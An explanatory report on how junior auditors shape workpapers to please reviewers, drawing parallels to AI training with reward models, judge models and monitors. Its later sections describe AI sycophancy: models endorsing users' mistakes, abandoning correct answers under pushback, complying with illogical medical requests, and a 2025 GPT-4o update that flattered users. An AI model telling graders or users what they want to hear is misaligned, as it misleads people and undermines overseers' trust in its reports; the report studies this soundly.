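# How auditors and AI models shape their work to please the people and systems that review it

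## How audit review works and where AI oversight resembles it

In a financial audit, an independent accounting firm examines a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they are fair. Junior auditors gather the evidence and write it up, and more senior auditors read the write-up and decide whether it is adequate. For about four decades, researchers have run experiments on how junior auditors change their work when they know or guess what the senior auditor would like to find. AI developers have built similar systems, in which a model produces work and a person or program scores it. In this report, the preparer is the person or model that does the work and writes it up, and the reviewer is the person or system that checks and judges it.

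### The audit team and its file

US law has required listed companies to publish audited accounts for more than 90 years. Congress later set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to write auditing standards, inspect audit firms and discipline auditors who break the rules (PCAOB, *Investor Bulletin*, 2025). The UK regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), describes the aim of an audit as "reasonable assurance" in *What is an audit?* (2025). The auditor reduces the risk of missing a material misstatement to an acceptably low level, but does not promise that the accounts are free of error. A misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts. Nobody can put a number on "acceptably low", so the auditor has to judge it. Auditors are also supposed to exercise professional skepticism, which the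 FRC says includes looking for evidence that contradicts the company's figures as well as evidence that supports them.

A typical audit team has four ranks. Staff auditors do most of the detailed testing, a senior runs the daily work, a manager oversees the whole engagement, and a partner is responsible for the audit opinion. Under the PCAOB's supervision standard, *AS 1201*, the partner may delegate much of the reviewing but remains responsible for it. Each reviewer must evaluate whether the team member did and documented the work, whether the procedure achieved its objective, and whether the results support the conclusion. The partner must personally read enough of the file to be satisfied about the significant judgments. The PCAOB's *AS 1220* then requires an engagement quality reviewer from outside the team to evaluate those judgments by talking to the team and reading its documents.

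*Perspectives about audit review notes*, by Kindy and Udeh, describes review as evaluating the procedures, documentation and opinion without repeating the preparer's work. Bamber and Ramsay reported in 2001 that audit managers spent more than half their time on review. Even so, reviewers learn about the client mostly from a file that someone else wrote.

That file consists of workpapers, which record the evidence the auditors gathered, what they did and what they concluded. It holds memoranda, schedules of figures, letters from banks or customers confirming balances, and correspondence. The PCAOB's *AS 1215*, in the version that takes effect on December 15, 2026, requires enough detail for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the engagement to understand what the team did, what it found, who did the work and who reviewed it. An oral explanation alone will not prove that somebody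 carried out a step missing from the file.

Two of the standard's rules are directly relevant to preparers who want to please their reviewers. Auditors must keep information they have identified on a significant issue that contradicts their final conclusion, and a team member who disagrees with the final conclusion on a significant matter should document the disagreement. The first rule covers only information the auditor has identified, so a preparer who never looked for contrary information has none to keep.

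The audit team has 14 days after the report's release to assemble the final version of its file. After that, auditors may add to the file if they record a date, a name and a reason, but they may not delete anything, and the firm must keep it for seven years. Next year's team will probably read it to plan its own work. A successor firm, advisers to the company's audit committee, and inspectors from the firm or the regulator may read it too, and if investors sue, lawyers can present it in court. A staff auditor therefore writes both for a senior on the team and for strangers who may read the file years later with a much less friendly interest, and these readers sometimes want different things.

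### Two judgments that recur in the experiments

In much of the experimental work, auditors do one of two tasks. The first is to explain an unexpected change in an account. The auditor estimates what a figure should be, using last year's results, budgets, industry data or facts from outside the ledger such as floor space or headcount, and compares the estimate with what the company recorded. Suppose the auditor expects a retailer's gross margin, the share of sales left after paying for the goods, to be about 30%, but the recorded figure is 34%. Management says it found a cheaper supplier. That may be true, but the margin would also rise if the company had overstated its closing inventory or left purchase invoices out of the books.

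Under the PCAOB's *AS 2305*, the auditor may ask management about a difference of this kind but should ordinarily corroborate the answer with other evidence. If the difference remains unexplained, the auditor has to test the account some other way and consider that the difference may itself indicate a higher risk of misstatement. The danger is that the auditor accepts a client's innocent explanation when there was in fact an error or fraud. Ballou (1996), in *The Use of Audit Working Paper Review*, called this a Type II error, the statistical term for missing a real effect, and tested whether reviewing the workpapers could reduce it.

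The other task is the going-concern judgment, in which the auditor decides whether there is substantial doubt that the company can stay in business. The PCAOB's *AS 2415* limits the period considered to one year from the date of the financial statements. Warning signs include recurring losses, loan defaults, suppliers who refuse the usual credit, and the loss of a principal customer. An auditor who sees enough of them must look at management's plans, such as selling assets or borrowing more, and assess how likely they are to work. If substantial doubt remains, the audit report should include a paragraph that says so, using the words "substantial doubt" and no conditional language. The auditor must also document the warning signs, the plans that mattered most, the evidence on those plans, and the conclusion.

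Both tasks suit experiments well because the evidence is mixed. Two competent auditors can disagree, and a preparer can favor one conclusion without writing anything false. In the going-concern task, auditors are not responsible for predicting the future, so a company's collapse within the year does not in itself show that the judgment was bad. A reviewer has to assess the reasoning in the file, because the outcome will not be known in time and may never show whether the judgment was sound.

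### Review as persuasion

*The Audit Review Process* (Rich, Solomon and Trotman, 1997) gave auditing researchers their usual way of thinking about review, as a form of persuasion. The preparer wants the reviewer to accept the file, knows something about that reviewer's tastes and concerns, and shapes the file's content or form to make a good impression. Researchers call this stylization. It can happen at five points, which are easiest to see in the retailer's 34% margin.

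1. *Gathering evidence.* A staff auditor who expects the senior to be content with the supplier story might read the new supply contract and stop there, where a more doubtful senior would have prompted a closer look at the stock count.
2. *Interpreting it.* The contract covers a third of the retailer's purchases. That can pass for confirmation, or it can look too small to explain four percentage points.
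3. *Choosing what to record.* A warehouse employee mentioned damaged stock. The preparer decides whether the remark belongs in the file.
4. *Ordering and framing.* The memo can open with the contract and mention the stock near the end, or the other way round, and "no exceptions noted" reads differently from "two items not tested".
5. *Formatting.* The preparer uses the layout, headings and cross-references that this senior is known to like.

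The five kinds of shaping vary widely in how easily a reviewer could notice them. A reviewer can see formatting but can't see a remark that was left out, and evidence that nobody gathered leaves no trace anywhere. The shaping that could do the most damage is therefore also the hardest to find by reading the file.

Rich, Solomon and Trotman thought much stylization was harmless and did not treat it as misconduct. A reviewer who likes to see the conclusion at the top of the page gets through the file faster when it is there. If a reviewer is known to worry about inventory, the preparer will test inventory more, which may be what the audit needed. Stylization becomes a problem when the preparer's sense of what the reviewer wants changes which evidence exists or what it seems to mean.

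They also pointed out that each reviewer becomes a preparer for the next level. The senior who reviewed the staff auditor's memo now has to get it past the manager, and the manager has to satisfy the partner. The partner concentrates on the significant findings, but people at lower levels first decided what looked significant. By the time the partner reads the material, it may have been adjusted several times to suit reviewers, with each change reasonable enough on its own.

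In *A field-based analysis of audit workpaper review* (Fargher, Mayorga and Trotman, 2005), very experienced audit seniors and managers in the public sector said that reviewers differed substantially in what they focused on. These auditors said they adapted both the presentation and the content of their workpapers to suit the reviewer. When reviewing others' work, they were less aware of preparers doing the same for them. These are self-reports from one setting, and people may be more willing to admit to changing a layout than to changing a test.

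Much of what researchers know comes from experiments rather than real files. Cameran, Ditillo and Pettinicchio, in *Reviewing the literature on audit teams* (2026), found 79 relevant papers published between 1999 and 2023. Experiments were by far the most common method, used in 35 of the papers, which they attribute partly to the difficulty of getting data from audit firms. Only seven of the 79 dealt with technology. Research on persuasion also extends beyond the review process. *Persuasion in Auditing*, a later literature review, sorts the research by who sends a message, what it contains and who receives it, and lists 26 questions still to study.

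### What reviewers write back

A reviewer who is not satisfied sends the preparer review notes, which are questions or instructions to clear before the file can move up. Roebuck and Trotman (1992) classified more than 3,000 real notes from 28 audits. According to Rich, Solomon and Trotman, they found that 28.7% of the notes asked for more audit work, 32.8% for further explanation and 20.6% for better documentation. Explanation and documentation together made up 53.4%, nearly twice the share that asked for more work. Some requests for explanation must have exposed real gaps in the evidence, so these categories don't cleanly separate problems of substance from problems of presentation. Still, a junior auditor whose notes followed this pattern would learn fairly quickly that writing the file differently can prevent many of them.

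The 1992 categories do not separate out notes that only express a reviewer's taste. Kindy and Udeh added a category for "reviewer preferences and stylization" when they surveyed 56 US auditors, and 35 of them (62.5%) said they had received such notes, more than for any other type. Kindy and Udeh asked which types the auditors remembered ever receiving, not how often, so the results cannot show what share of notes are about taste. Fourteen of the 56 ranked preference notes as the type they learned most from, the highest count for any type, though the differences between types were not statistically significant. One respondent, however, complained that such preferences vary from year to year and from auditor to auditor.

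Reviewers may not realize what preparers learn from their notes. In *Audit roles and the review process*, Ater, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) surveyed 215 auditors, from staff to partners, at the Big 4 and one other international firm. Reviewers believed their notes were mainly about conclusions, but preparers saw notes about both conclusions and documentation.

### The same arrangement around an AI model

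Developers first train a language model to predict text. They usually then fine-tune it on good answers written by people, and after that apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs with high rewards more likely. The grader is the person, program or model whose score determines the reward or the model's test result.

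A simple program can grade some work, such as by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running code against its tests. No comparable program exists for a letter of advice or a summary, so developers ask people to choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) traces it to Christiano and colleagues, who in 2017 trained Atari-playing and robotic agents from pairwise human preferences.

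The reward model gives each answer a score *r*. In the standard form, set out in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), the probability that a person prefers answer *y*₁ to answer *y*₂ for a prompt *x* is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The formula does not include accuracy. If raters tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a well-trained reward model will score the confident one higher, which is correct under its training objective. *Reinforcement Learning from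 Human Feedback* (2026) describes the developer's problem as inferring a hidden reward function from preferences that are noisy and may differ from one person to the next.

The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores from the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the version before this stage. Developers use a reward model because human comparisons are slow and expensive. An audit partner delegates the first review to a manager for much the same reason. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes how developers can repeat the cycle, collecting fresh human judgments on the updated model's answers and using them to refine the reward model. Without that step, the language model would keep adapting to a fixed estimate of human preferences.

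Two other common reviewers are model judges and monitors. A model judge is a language model that scores or compares another model's outputs using written criteria. Developers use these judges in both training and tests. A monitor checks a model's outputs or actions as it works and flags or blocks those that look dangerous. A monitor's verdicts may not be used in training, and in that case monitoring is more like an inspection than a senior auditor's review notes.

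Many current models also write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, often improves the answer. It also gives a reviewer something to read besides the result, much as workpapers do. The resemblance is limited because the written steps may not be a complete or accurate account of the computation that produced the answer. And if a grader scores the reasoning as well as the result, training will shape the reasoning too.

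Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to say what its audience wants to hear at the expense of accuracy. For example, a model might endorse a user's wrong answer to a physics problem, or abandon a correct answer when the user pushes back. Sycophancy is the closest AI counterpart to harmful stylization, but it can arise differently. An auditor usually knows who the reviewer is and can form a view of what that person wants. A model may do the same if the prompt contains clues, but training on the judgments of people who like agreement could be enough to make it agree more often, without it having anything that amounts to a belief about a reviewer.

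| In an audit | Around an AI model | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Staff auditor, or any reviewer writing for the next level up | The model that produces the work | The auditor has a career and legal duties |
| Senior, manager or partner | Human rater, reward model or judge model | A reward model scores far more outputs than any person could read |
| Workpapers | The output, the chain of thought and any log of actions | Auditors must keep contrary evidence they have identified on significant issues; a chain of thought may omit it |
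| Review notes and appraisals | Rewards and preference labels | A note gives a reason; a reward is only a number |
| Engagement quality reviewer, inspectors, courts | Monitors and outside testers | A monitor can step in while the work is still going on |
| Stylization | Sycophancy and other fitting of work to the grader | Training can produce it without any view of who the grader is |

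## Why agreeing with the reviewer pays

A reviewer who doesn't repeat the preparer's work often has no independent check on the conclusion except their own opinion of what it should be. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) models a firm that evaluates its workers by that check. To encourage effort, the firm rewards reports that come close to the manager's view, but this also gives workers a reason to find out what the manager thinks and report that. The pay scheme itself makes workers want to conform, even if nobody is timid or vain.

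The economist Robin Hanson restates the model plainly in a blog post, *Why Yes Men*. A boss needs to know some number, such as the best value for a design parameter. An employee can investigate and will estimate it more accurately by working harder. The boss has a rougher estimate of the same number. If nobody will ever learn more than these two estimates reveal, the boss can reward accuracy only by rewarding closeness to the boss's own estimate. A boss with several employees can also compare their estimates, but that gives them a reason to follow common opinion. If an employee can also investigate what the boss's estimate is, that work may pay very well, but it doesn't help the boss learn the number.

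Reviewers often appraise an auditor's judgment before anyone learns much more about whether it was right. For example, a senior may appraise a staff auditor long before anyone knows whether the client's customers paid their bills or whether the client survived the year.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a preparer has to estimate how much money a client's customers will fail to pay, in thousands of dollars. The preparer's own testing gives 40, with a standard error (the typical size of the error in such an estimate) of 10. The reviewer knows the details less well, so the reviewer's opinion of the amount has a standard error of 20. The preparer has not heard this opinion but has a hint that it is 70, perhaps from a remark about last year's figure. As an estimate of the reviewer's opinion, the hint has a standard error of 10.

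Call the true figure *X*, the preparer's estimate *S*, the reviewer's opinion *B* and the hint *H*. Then

$$S = X + e_S, \qquad B = X + e_B, \qquad H = B + e_H$$

where the three errors are independent and have standard errors of 10, 20 and 10. The preparer has no other information about *X*.

The standard way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its standard error. As an estimate of the truth, the preparer's own figure has a variance of 100. The hint can miss the truth for two reasons: the reviewer may be wrong, and the preparer may have misread the reviewer. Its variance is therefore 400 + 100 = 500, and the best estimate of the truth is

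$$\hat X = \frac{40/100 + 70/500}{1/100 + 1/500} = \tfrac{5}{6}(40) + \tfrac{1}{6}(70) = 45$$

For guessing the reviewer's opinion, the variances swap places. The hint now has a variance of 100, and the preparer's own figure has a variance of 100 + 400 = 500, because both the preparer and the reviewer may have missed the truth. The best guess is

$$\hat B = \frac{40/500 + 70/100}{1/500 + 1/100} = \tfrac{1}{6}(40) + \tfrac{5}{6}(70) = 65$$

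Without the hint, the honest report and the report most likely to match the reviewer are both 40, so a preparer who knows nothing about the reviewer's opinion can do no better than report an honest estimate. With the hint, the honest report is 45 and the report most likely to match the reviewer is 65.

Suppose the preparer's rating falls with the square of the gap between the report and the reviewer's opinion. The preparer still doesn't know that opinion exactly, so even a report of 65 has an expected squared gap of about 83, compared with about 483 for the honest report of 45.

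The hint also reduces the reward for care. Without it, a careful preparer with a standard error of 10 has an expected squared gap of 500, compared with 800 for a careless one with a standard error of 20, so care is rewarded, as the firm intended. With the hint, and with each preparer making the best guess at the reviewer's opinion, the figures are 83 and 89, so the reward almost vanishes. The careful preparer would gain much more from a better hint. Halving the hint's standard error to 5 would reduce the expected squared gap from 83 to 24.

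The reviewer loses information. Someone who believes the figure is 70 and receives a report of 65 will probably take it as support, although most of the 65 is the reviewer's own view. Even a reviewer who knows exactly how the preparer combined the numbers can't fully recover the preparer's own estimate, because that means multiplying the report by six and subtracting five times the reviewer's opinion, which also multiplies any error in the hint by five. If the preparer had reported the 40, the reviewer could have combined it with their own opinion and cut their standard error from 20 to about 9. The conforming report cuts it only to about 19.

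In general, the difference between the conforming report and the honest one is

$$\hat B - \hat X = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_B^2 + \sigma_H^2}\,(H - S)$$

where each σ is a standard error. In the example this is 400/600 of 30, or 20. The distortion disappears if the reviewer is always right. With a reviewer whose standard error was 5, the honest report would be about 53 and the conforming one about 57, so following an expert's hints is mostly sound practice. The trouble is that a preparer may not know how expert the reviewer is on this particular question.

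A vaguer hint also shrinks the distortion, so Hanson says a boss in this model should hide their opinion until the last possible moment. Real bosses with yes-men tend to make their opinions clear instead. Hanson suggests that they may want to display dominance, or may be judged by their own bosses partly on whether their subordinates agree with them. He offers no data for either explanation, though audit teams do have the layers of bosses that the second one requires.

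Prendergast's firm could instead give up incentive pay and accept less effort in return for honesty. The model also predicts that the firm will centralize decisions more than it would if its workers had no wish to conform. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, disputed that this trade-off is necessary, showing that an optimally designed contract can get both full effort and truthful reports. But a senior who fills in a staff appraisal is not designing an optimal contract, so the simple scheme in the example is probably closer to what happens.

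### How reviewers rate agreement

In *Audit reviewers' evaluation of subordinates' work quality*, Tan and Shankar (2010) found that subordinates whose workpapers were consistent with the reviewer's opinion received better performance ratings. In *The Effect of Review Mode and Reviewer Preference on Auditors' Performance*, Duh, Lin and Liao (2016) treat this result as a reason for subordinates to align themselves with their reviewers.

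A reviewer could rate people this way without any favoritism, because agreement is some evidence of good work. In the same example without the hint, imagine a reviewer who thinks the preparer is equally likely to be careful or careless. If the report matches the reviewer's opinion exactly, the probability that the preparer was careful rises to about 56%. If the report is 30 away, it falls to about 47%. These changes are too small to justify marking someone down heavily for disagreeing. Once preparers can guess the opinion, careless ones match it nearly as well as careful ones, so agreement becomes very weak evidence of quality.

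Duh and colleagues expect reviewers to judge subordinates by their conclusions, partly because it is easier for a reviewer to see whether a conclusion matches their own position than to evaluate the evidence behind it. In the retailer's case, a senior can see at once that a memo accepts the cheaper-supplier story, but needs much longer to decide whether the auditor tested enough inventory.

Preparers can learn a reviewer's opinion from review notes. Most of the auditors Kindy and Udeh surveyed had received notes about a reviewer's preferences, and some said they learned most from those notes. Kindy and Udeh relate this to earlier findings that auditors lean toward the specific wishes of superiors they see as more expert. This may be the kind of honest deference that the formula supports. A junior auditor who reads in a note that the client's bad-debt estimates are always too low can learn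 something true about bad debts, but also gets a hint about the answer this reviewer will want next year.

The survey can't separate these two kinds of learning, because Kindy and Udeh did not test what the respondents did after receiving the notes. It would still help if reviewers followed their advice to identify the issue in each note, explain why it is an issue, and give guidance on how to address it. Preparers who know the reason for a request can judge whether it applies to the next client, rather than simply complying with the reviewer's preference.

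### How people respond to an audience

In the yes-men model, conformity is the result of a calculation, but in psychology it can also be a way to avoid calculating. Psychologists define accountability as the expectation of having to justify one's work to someone. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested three ways people cope with it. Which one people use depends on whether they know their audience's view and whether they have already committed to a position.

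People who know their audience's view and have no position of their own to defend tend to drift toward that view. Tetlock and colleagues called this the acceptability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people pick a position the audience will accept and avoid the work of weighing alternatives. People who don't know the audience's view can't take this shortcut, so they tend to anticipate objections and consider more sides of the question, which is called preemptive self-criticism. In defensive bolstering, people who have already taken a position spend most of their mental effort justifying it.

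The same staff auditor could do all three on the bad-debt estimate. If the auditor knows beforehand that the senior expects 70, the auditor finds reasons to raise the estimate. If nobody on the team has worked with the senior, the auditor checks old invoices and late payments more carefully, in case the senior asks awkward questions. And if the auditor has already signed a memo that says 40 when the senior challenges it, the auditor may defend 40 at greater length without doing any new testing. Review can therefore make preparers more stubborn or more compliant, depending on when they learn the reviewer's opinion.

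Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on accountability and concluded that it improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People should learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. That audience should care about accuracy, care more about how people decide than what they decide, be reasonably well informed, and have a legitimate reason to ask. An audit reviewer meets several of these conditions, but a preparer who has worked for the same senior for two years probably knows that senior's views.

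When the reviewer's opinion is unknown, Prendergast's economic model predicts that workers will try to discover it, while Tetlock's psychological research predicts that they will think harder about the problem. Auditing research gives some support to Tetlock's prediction. According to Duh and colleagues, studies in which auditors did not know the reviewer's preference found that accountability increased their effort, accuracy and consensus. It also had drawbacks, since accountable auditors became more conservative and read too much into irrelevant information. But participants in a short experiment have little chance to ask around about the reviewer, whereas auditors can easily do so at work.

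People may also conform without noticing. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) studied a different pressure, the wish to please the client whose managers hire the audit firm and pay its fees. They argued that most professionals are unaware of the gradual build-up of pressures to slant their conclusions, and they advised skepticism toward auditors who say they are independent. If this also applies to pressure from reviewers, a preparer who says the senior's opinion made no difference may be sincere but wrong. To measure the effect, researchers need to compare the judgments of auditors who have different reviewers, and they have run many such experiments.

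### The same incentive in AI training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a human rater acts as the reviewer. Raters who compare two answers have to judge accuracy partly by what they already believe, so an answer that agrees with a rater's mistake can beat a correct one. The prompt often shows which answer would be welcome, as when a user writes "I'm fairly sure this contract is valid." Some models also infer what their grader rewards and act on it, but the incentive to agree exists even when they do not. The incentive does not arise in the same way when a program checks an answer against a known solution, because the score does not depend on anyone's opinion.

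Sharma and colleagues provided the best-known early evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They tested five leading AI assistants of the time on varied free-form writing tasks and found sycophancy in all five. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes how they then looked for a cause in hh-rlhf, a training dataset from the AI company Anthropic that records which of two answers people preferred. People were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Optimizing a model's answers against preference models, also called reward models, sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement.

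The pattern in the dataset is ambiguous by itself because users are often right, so a rater who cares only about accuracy will also choose many answers that agree with the user. Sharma and colleagues' direct comparisons are stronger evidence, because both people and preference models sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one. This does not mean that raters usually prefer flattery to truth, but training can encourage sycophancy even if they only sometimes do.

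A second illustration, again with invented numbers, shows how a slight preference can grow. Suppose a model can either agree with a mistaken user or correct the user, and raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time. Under the reward-model formula in the previous section, the agreeing answer then scores higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the earlier model, the probability *p* of agreeing changes as follows at the theoretical optimum:

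$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}} \times e^{(r_{\text{agree}} - r_{\text{correct}})/\beta}$$

With β at 0.1, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of about 7.4. A model that agreed with the mistaken user 20% of the time before training would do so about 65% of the time afterwards, or about 93% with a weaker penalty of 0.05. If raters instead chose the correction 55% of the time, a β of 0.1 would cut agreement from 20% to about 3%. Real training only approximates this optimum, so these figures are a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size. But they show that a model can end up agreeing much more often than its raters' preferences alone would suggest.

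*Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) proposes a possible mechanism behind the preference. A rater may mark an answer down because its content is wrong or because it causes social discomfort, and the reward mixes the two kinds of dissatisfaction together. When a model receives a low score for contradicting someone, the reason can't be recovered from the score. Sharma and colleagues' results are consistent with this mechanism but also with others.

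Later studies have mostly measured how models behave. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* cites Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time, and Cheng and colleagues (2025), who found that models would validate either side of a moral conflict, depending on whose perspective the prompt presented. Neither result measures what raters reward, and models could also have learned some of this agreeableness from the text they were trained on before any human feedback.

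The problem became public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o, a model many people used through ChatGPT, so flattering that it was unreliable. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI acknowledged can favor more agreeable answers. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI made the changes together, it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

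Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. The company released the model anyway because its other evaluations looked good and users in a small test seemed to like it. Those users judged it by much the same standard as the people whose thumbs-up ratings had helped train it.

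## Experiments in which auditors knew what their reviewer wanted

To measure how a reviewer's opinion affects a preparer's work, researchers randomly assign auditors to groups. They give every group the same client and facts, but tell each group something different about the manager who will review its work. If the groups' conclusions then differ by more than chance can explain, what they were told about the manager must have caused the difference.

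Most of these experiments compare managers who want auditors to trust the client's explanations (a "credence preference") with managers who want auditors to doubt and test those explanations (a "skepticism preference"). Auditors usually shift toward the manager's view, but the shift is smaller and less certain than it appears from some published figures. Only one experiment measured both the evidence auditors wrote down and the conclusions they reached, and the shift was much clearer in the evidence.

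### Planting a preference

*The influence of auditors' justification processes on their decisions* (Peecher, 1996) reports an early experiment of this kind, and later researchers adapted its wording. *Accountability, Task Characteristics and Audit Judgments* (Duh, Chang and Chen, 2007) includes the materials given to auditors at a Big 4 firm in Taiwan. Auditors in the accountable group read that their manager would review their judgments, ask them to explain them at a meeting a week later, and evaluate their performance, which would affect their promotion and pay. They also had to sign their answers.

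In the credence version, the manager wants the team to finish on time and worries about costly investigations that lack a good reason. The manager also calls the client's information credible and expects auditors to justify any excessive hours. The strongest hint is the last sentence, where auditors read that they believe "the likelihood the manager will accept the client-provided explanation is 80%."

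In the skepticism version, the likelihood was 10%. This manager thought the client's explanations had low credibility, worried that auditors would accept them too readily, and went through every detail in the workpapers. A third group got no percentage, and its manager wanted auditors to be objective, neither relying too heavily on the client nor ignoring what the client said.

Duh and colleagues arrived at this wording after gentler versions failed. They first tried Peecher's own text on auditors with similar experience, and the groups did not differ significantly in what they thought the manager preferred. A revised text also failed, but a third version, which they tried on 24 auditors, worked. The researchers wrote the text in English and then had it translated into Chinese, which may have obscured some of its meaning. The final experiment tests how auditors respond to a preference that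 is hard to miss. Most remarks by real managers are vaguer, though auditors who have known a manager for a long time can still tell what the manager prefers.

### Where auditors followed the reviewer and where they did not

In Peecher's 1996 experiment, as Duh and colleagues summarize it, auditors judged how likely a client's explanation was to account for changes that had increased its income. Each auditor judged one client whose managers had high integrity and one whose managers had low integrity. For the high-integrity client, auditors whose reviewer preferred credence found the explanation more plausible than auditors whose reviewer preferred objectivity or skepticism. For the low-integrity client, the reviewer's preference made no detectable difference.

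This is partly reassuring, because a trusting reviewer did not lead auditors to believe a client they had reason to distrust. But managers who intend to deceive their auditors will try to look honest, so auditors may be most influenced by a reviewer's trust when a deception is working. Duh and colleagues point out that because each auditor saw both kinds of client, the contrast may have led them to pay more attention to integrity than they would on a real audit, where they see one client at a time.

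*Consequentiality, justification and auditors' decision processes* (Peecher, 1994) reports two experiments, one with auditing students and one with auditors who had two to seven years' experience. The reviewer's preference, what participants knew about the client, and whether they had to list alternative explanations jointly affected how readily participants accepted the client's explanation and how widely they looked for other causes without being asked.

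They also affected how much participants relied on the congruence heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people favor questions that would get a "yes" if their preferred explanation were true. For the retailer whose margin rose to 34%, such a question might be whether it had signed a contract with a cheaper supplier. The answer would be yes if the supplier explained the whole increase, but it could also be yes if the retailer had also overstated its inventory. An auditor who relies on such questions can do a fair amount of work without ever testing the client's explanation.

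In other experiments, the reviewer had a view about the conclusion itself. Tan, Jubb and Houghton (1997) asked auditors to assess the risk that a client's inventory had become obsolete, and varied the supervisor's assessment of that risk. Duh and colleagues report that the supervisor's assessment significantly influenced the auditors'.

Buchman, Tetlock and Reed (1996) asked auditors to choose an opinion for a client facing a lawsuit with an uncertain outcome. The opinion could be unqualified (clean) or qualified (with a reservation). According to Duh and colleagues, auditors who answered to the client and knew what it wanted chose the unqualified opinion, while those who answered to a partner known to prefer a qualified opinion chose that one. Real auditors answer to both at once, so the experiment can't show which would influence them more.

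In *The influence of client and partner preferences on audit judgments*, Gramling (1995) found that a partner's preferred approach to auditing did not significantly change audit managers' judgments. The managers, all from one firm, had to decide how much they could rely on work by the client's internal audit department. Their partners preferred different approaches, and some managers had a client that was pressing hard for lower fees. Fee pressure made the managers rely more on the internal auditors.

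Gramling's participants were more senior than those in most of these experiments, which may have made them less eager to please. The partner's preference was also about how to audit in general, so the participants may not have been able to tell from it which answer the partner wanted for this client. Either difference could explain the result, or the effect may have been too small for the experiment to detect.

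Gramling also recorded how many pieces of information each manager asked for and how they rated each piece. Neither measure explained the effect of fee pressure, nor did the managers' ratings of the internal audit department, which were fairly low in every group. Gramling suggested that the pressure had changed how good the department needed to be before the managers would rely on it. If so, people can please someone by lowering the standard they apply, even if they collect the same evidence and describe it the same way.

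### How far a belief moves

Duh, Chang and Chen measured auditors' beliefs both before and after they learned the manager's preference. The client was a semiconductor company whose gross margin had risen from 5% of sales to 22% in a year, while the industry average had risen from 14% to 19%. The controller attributed the company's increase to logic chips made for other manufacturers, which had grown from 3% of sales to 34%, and to a better manufacturing process, which had reduced unit costs.

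An auditor could check the first reason with the figures in the case. The logic chips earned a margin of about 26% and the company's memory chips about 20%. At those margins, selling more logic chips would account for only about 2 percentage points of the 17-point increase in the overall margin. Almost all the rest would have to come from lower costs, and the case contained no independent evidence about those. The auditors rated from 0 to 100 how likely the controller's explanation was to account for at least 85% of the increase.

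Other auditors in the experiment tested the same company's controls over purchasing, a more structured task with clearer guidelines and fewer possible answers. In two of 32 purchases, the invoice price was higher than the price on the purchase order, and a director said the suppliers had raised their prices after the company sent the orders. Duh and colleagues expected the manager's preference to matter less here, because clear guidelines would leave less room to justify a favored answer.

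| Task | Manager's preference | Auditors | Starting belief | Final belief | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin increase (less structured) | Credence | 12 | 62.5 | 70.0 | +7.5 |
| | Objectivity | 11 | 67.3 | 64.5 | −2.7 |
| | Skepticism | 13 | 73.1 | 64.6 | −8.5 |
| Purchasing controls (more structured) | Credence | 15 | 72.0 | 65.3 | −6.7 |
| | Objectivity | 16 | 70.6 | 62.5 | −8.1 |
| | Skepticism | 15 | 68.0 | 59.3 | −8.7 |

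On the margin task, the credence group became more confident in the client's explanation and the skepticism group became less confident. Their changes differed by 16 points, and chance alone would produce a difference this large in about four of every 1,000 such experiments (p = 0.004). On the purchasing task, all three groups became less confident by similar amounts. Duh and colleagues concluded that auditors conform to their reviewers on loosely structured tasks but not on structured ones.

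The starting beliefs make this conclusion doubtful. On the margin task, the skepticism group happened to begin with the most trust in the client and the credence group with the least, a difference of 10.6 points. By the end, the credence group's trust was 5.4 points higher than the skepticism group's. About two-thirds of the 16-point gap therefore comes from a difference that existed before the groups knew anything about the manager's preference.

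People who give an unusually high or low rating the first time tend to give a more ordinary one the second time, regardless of what they learn in between. This regression to the mean would raise the credence group's ratings and lower the skepticism group's, just as conformity would.

Comparing only the final beliefs avoids this problem, and they did not differ significantly among the three groups (p = 0.37). A more sensitive test adjusts the final beliefs for the part of the starting difference that normally carries over. Duh and colleagues ran such a test on the credence and skepticism groups and called the result significant, but the two statistics they reported for it are inconsistent with each other for a comparison of 25 auditors. Redoing the test from their published means and standard deviations gives an adjusted gap of about 7.5 points and a p value of about 0.06. The auditors probably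 moved toward the manager, but by about half as much as the raw changes suggest.

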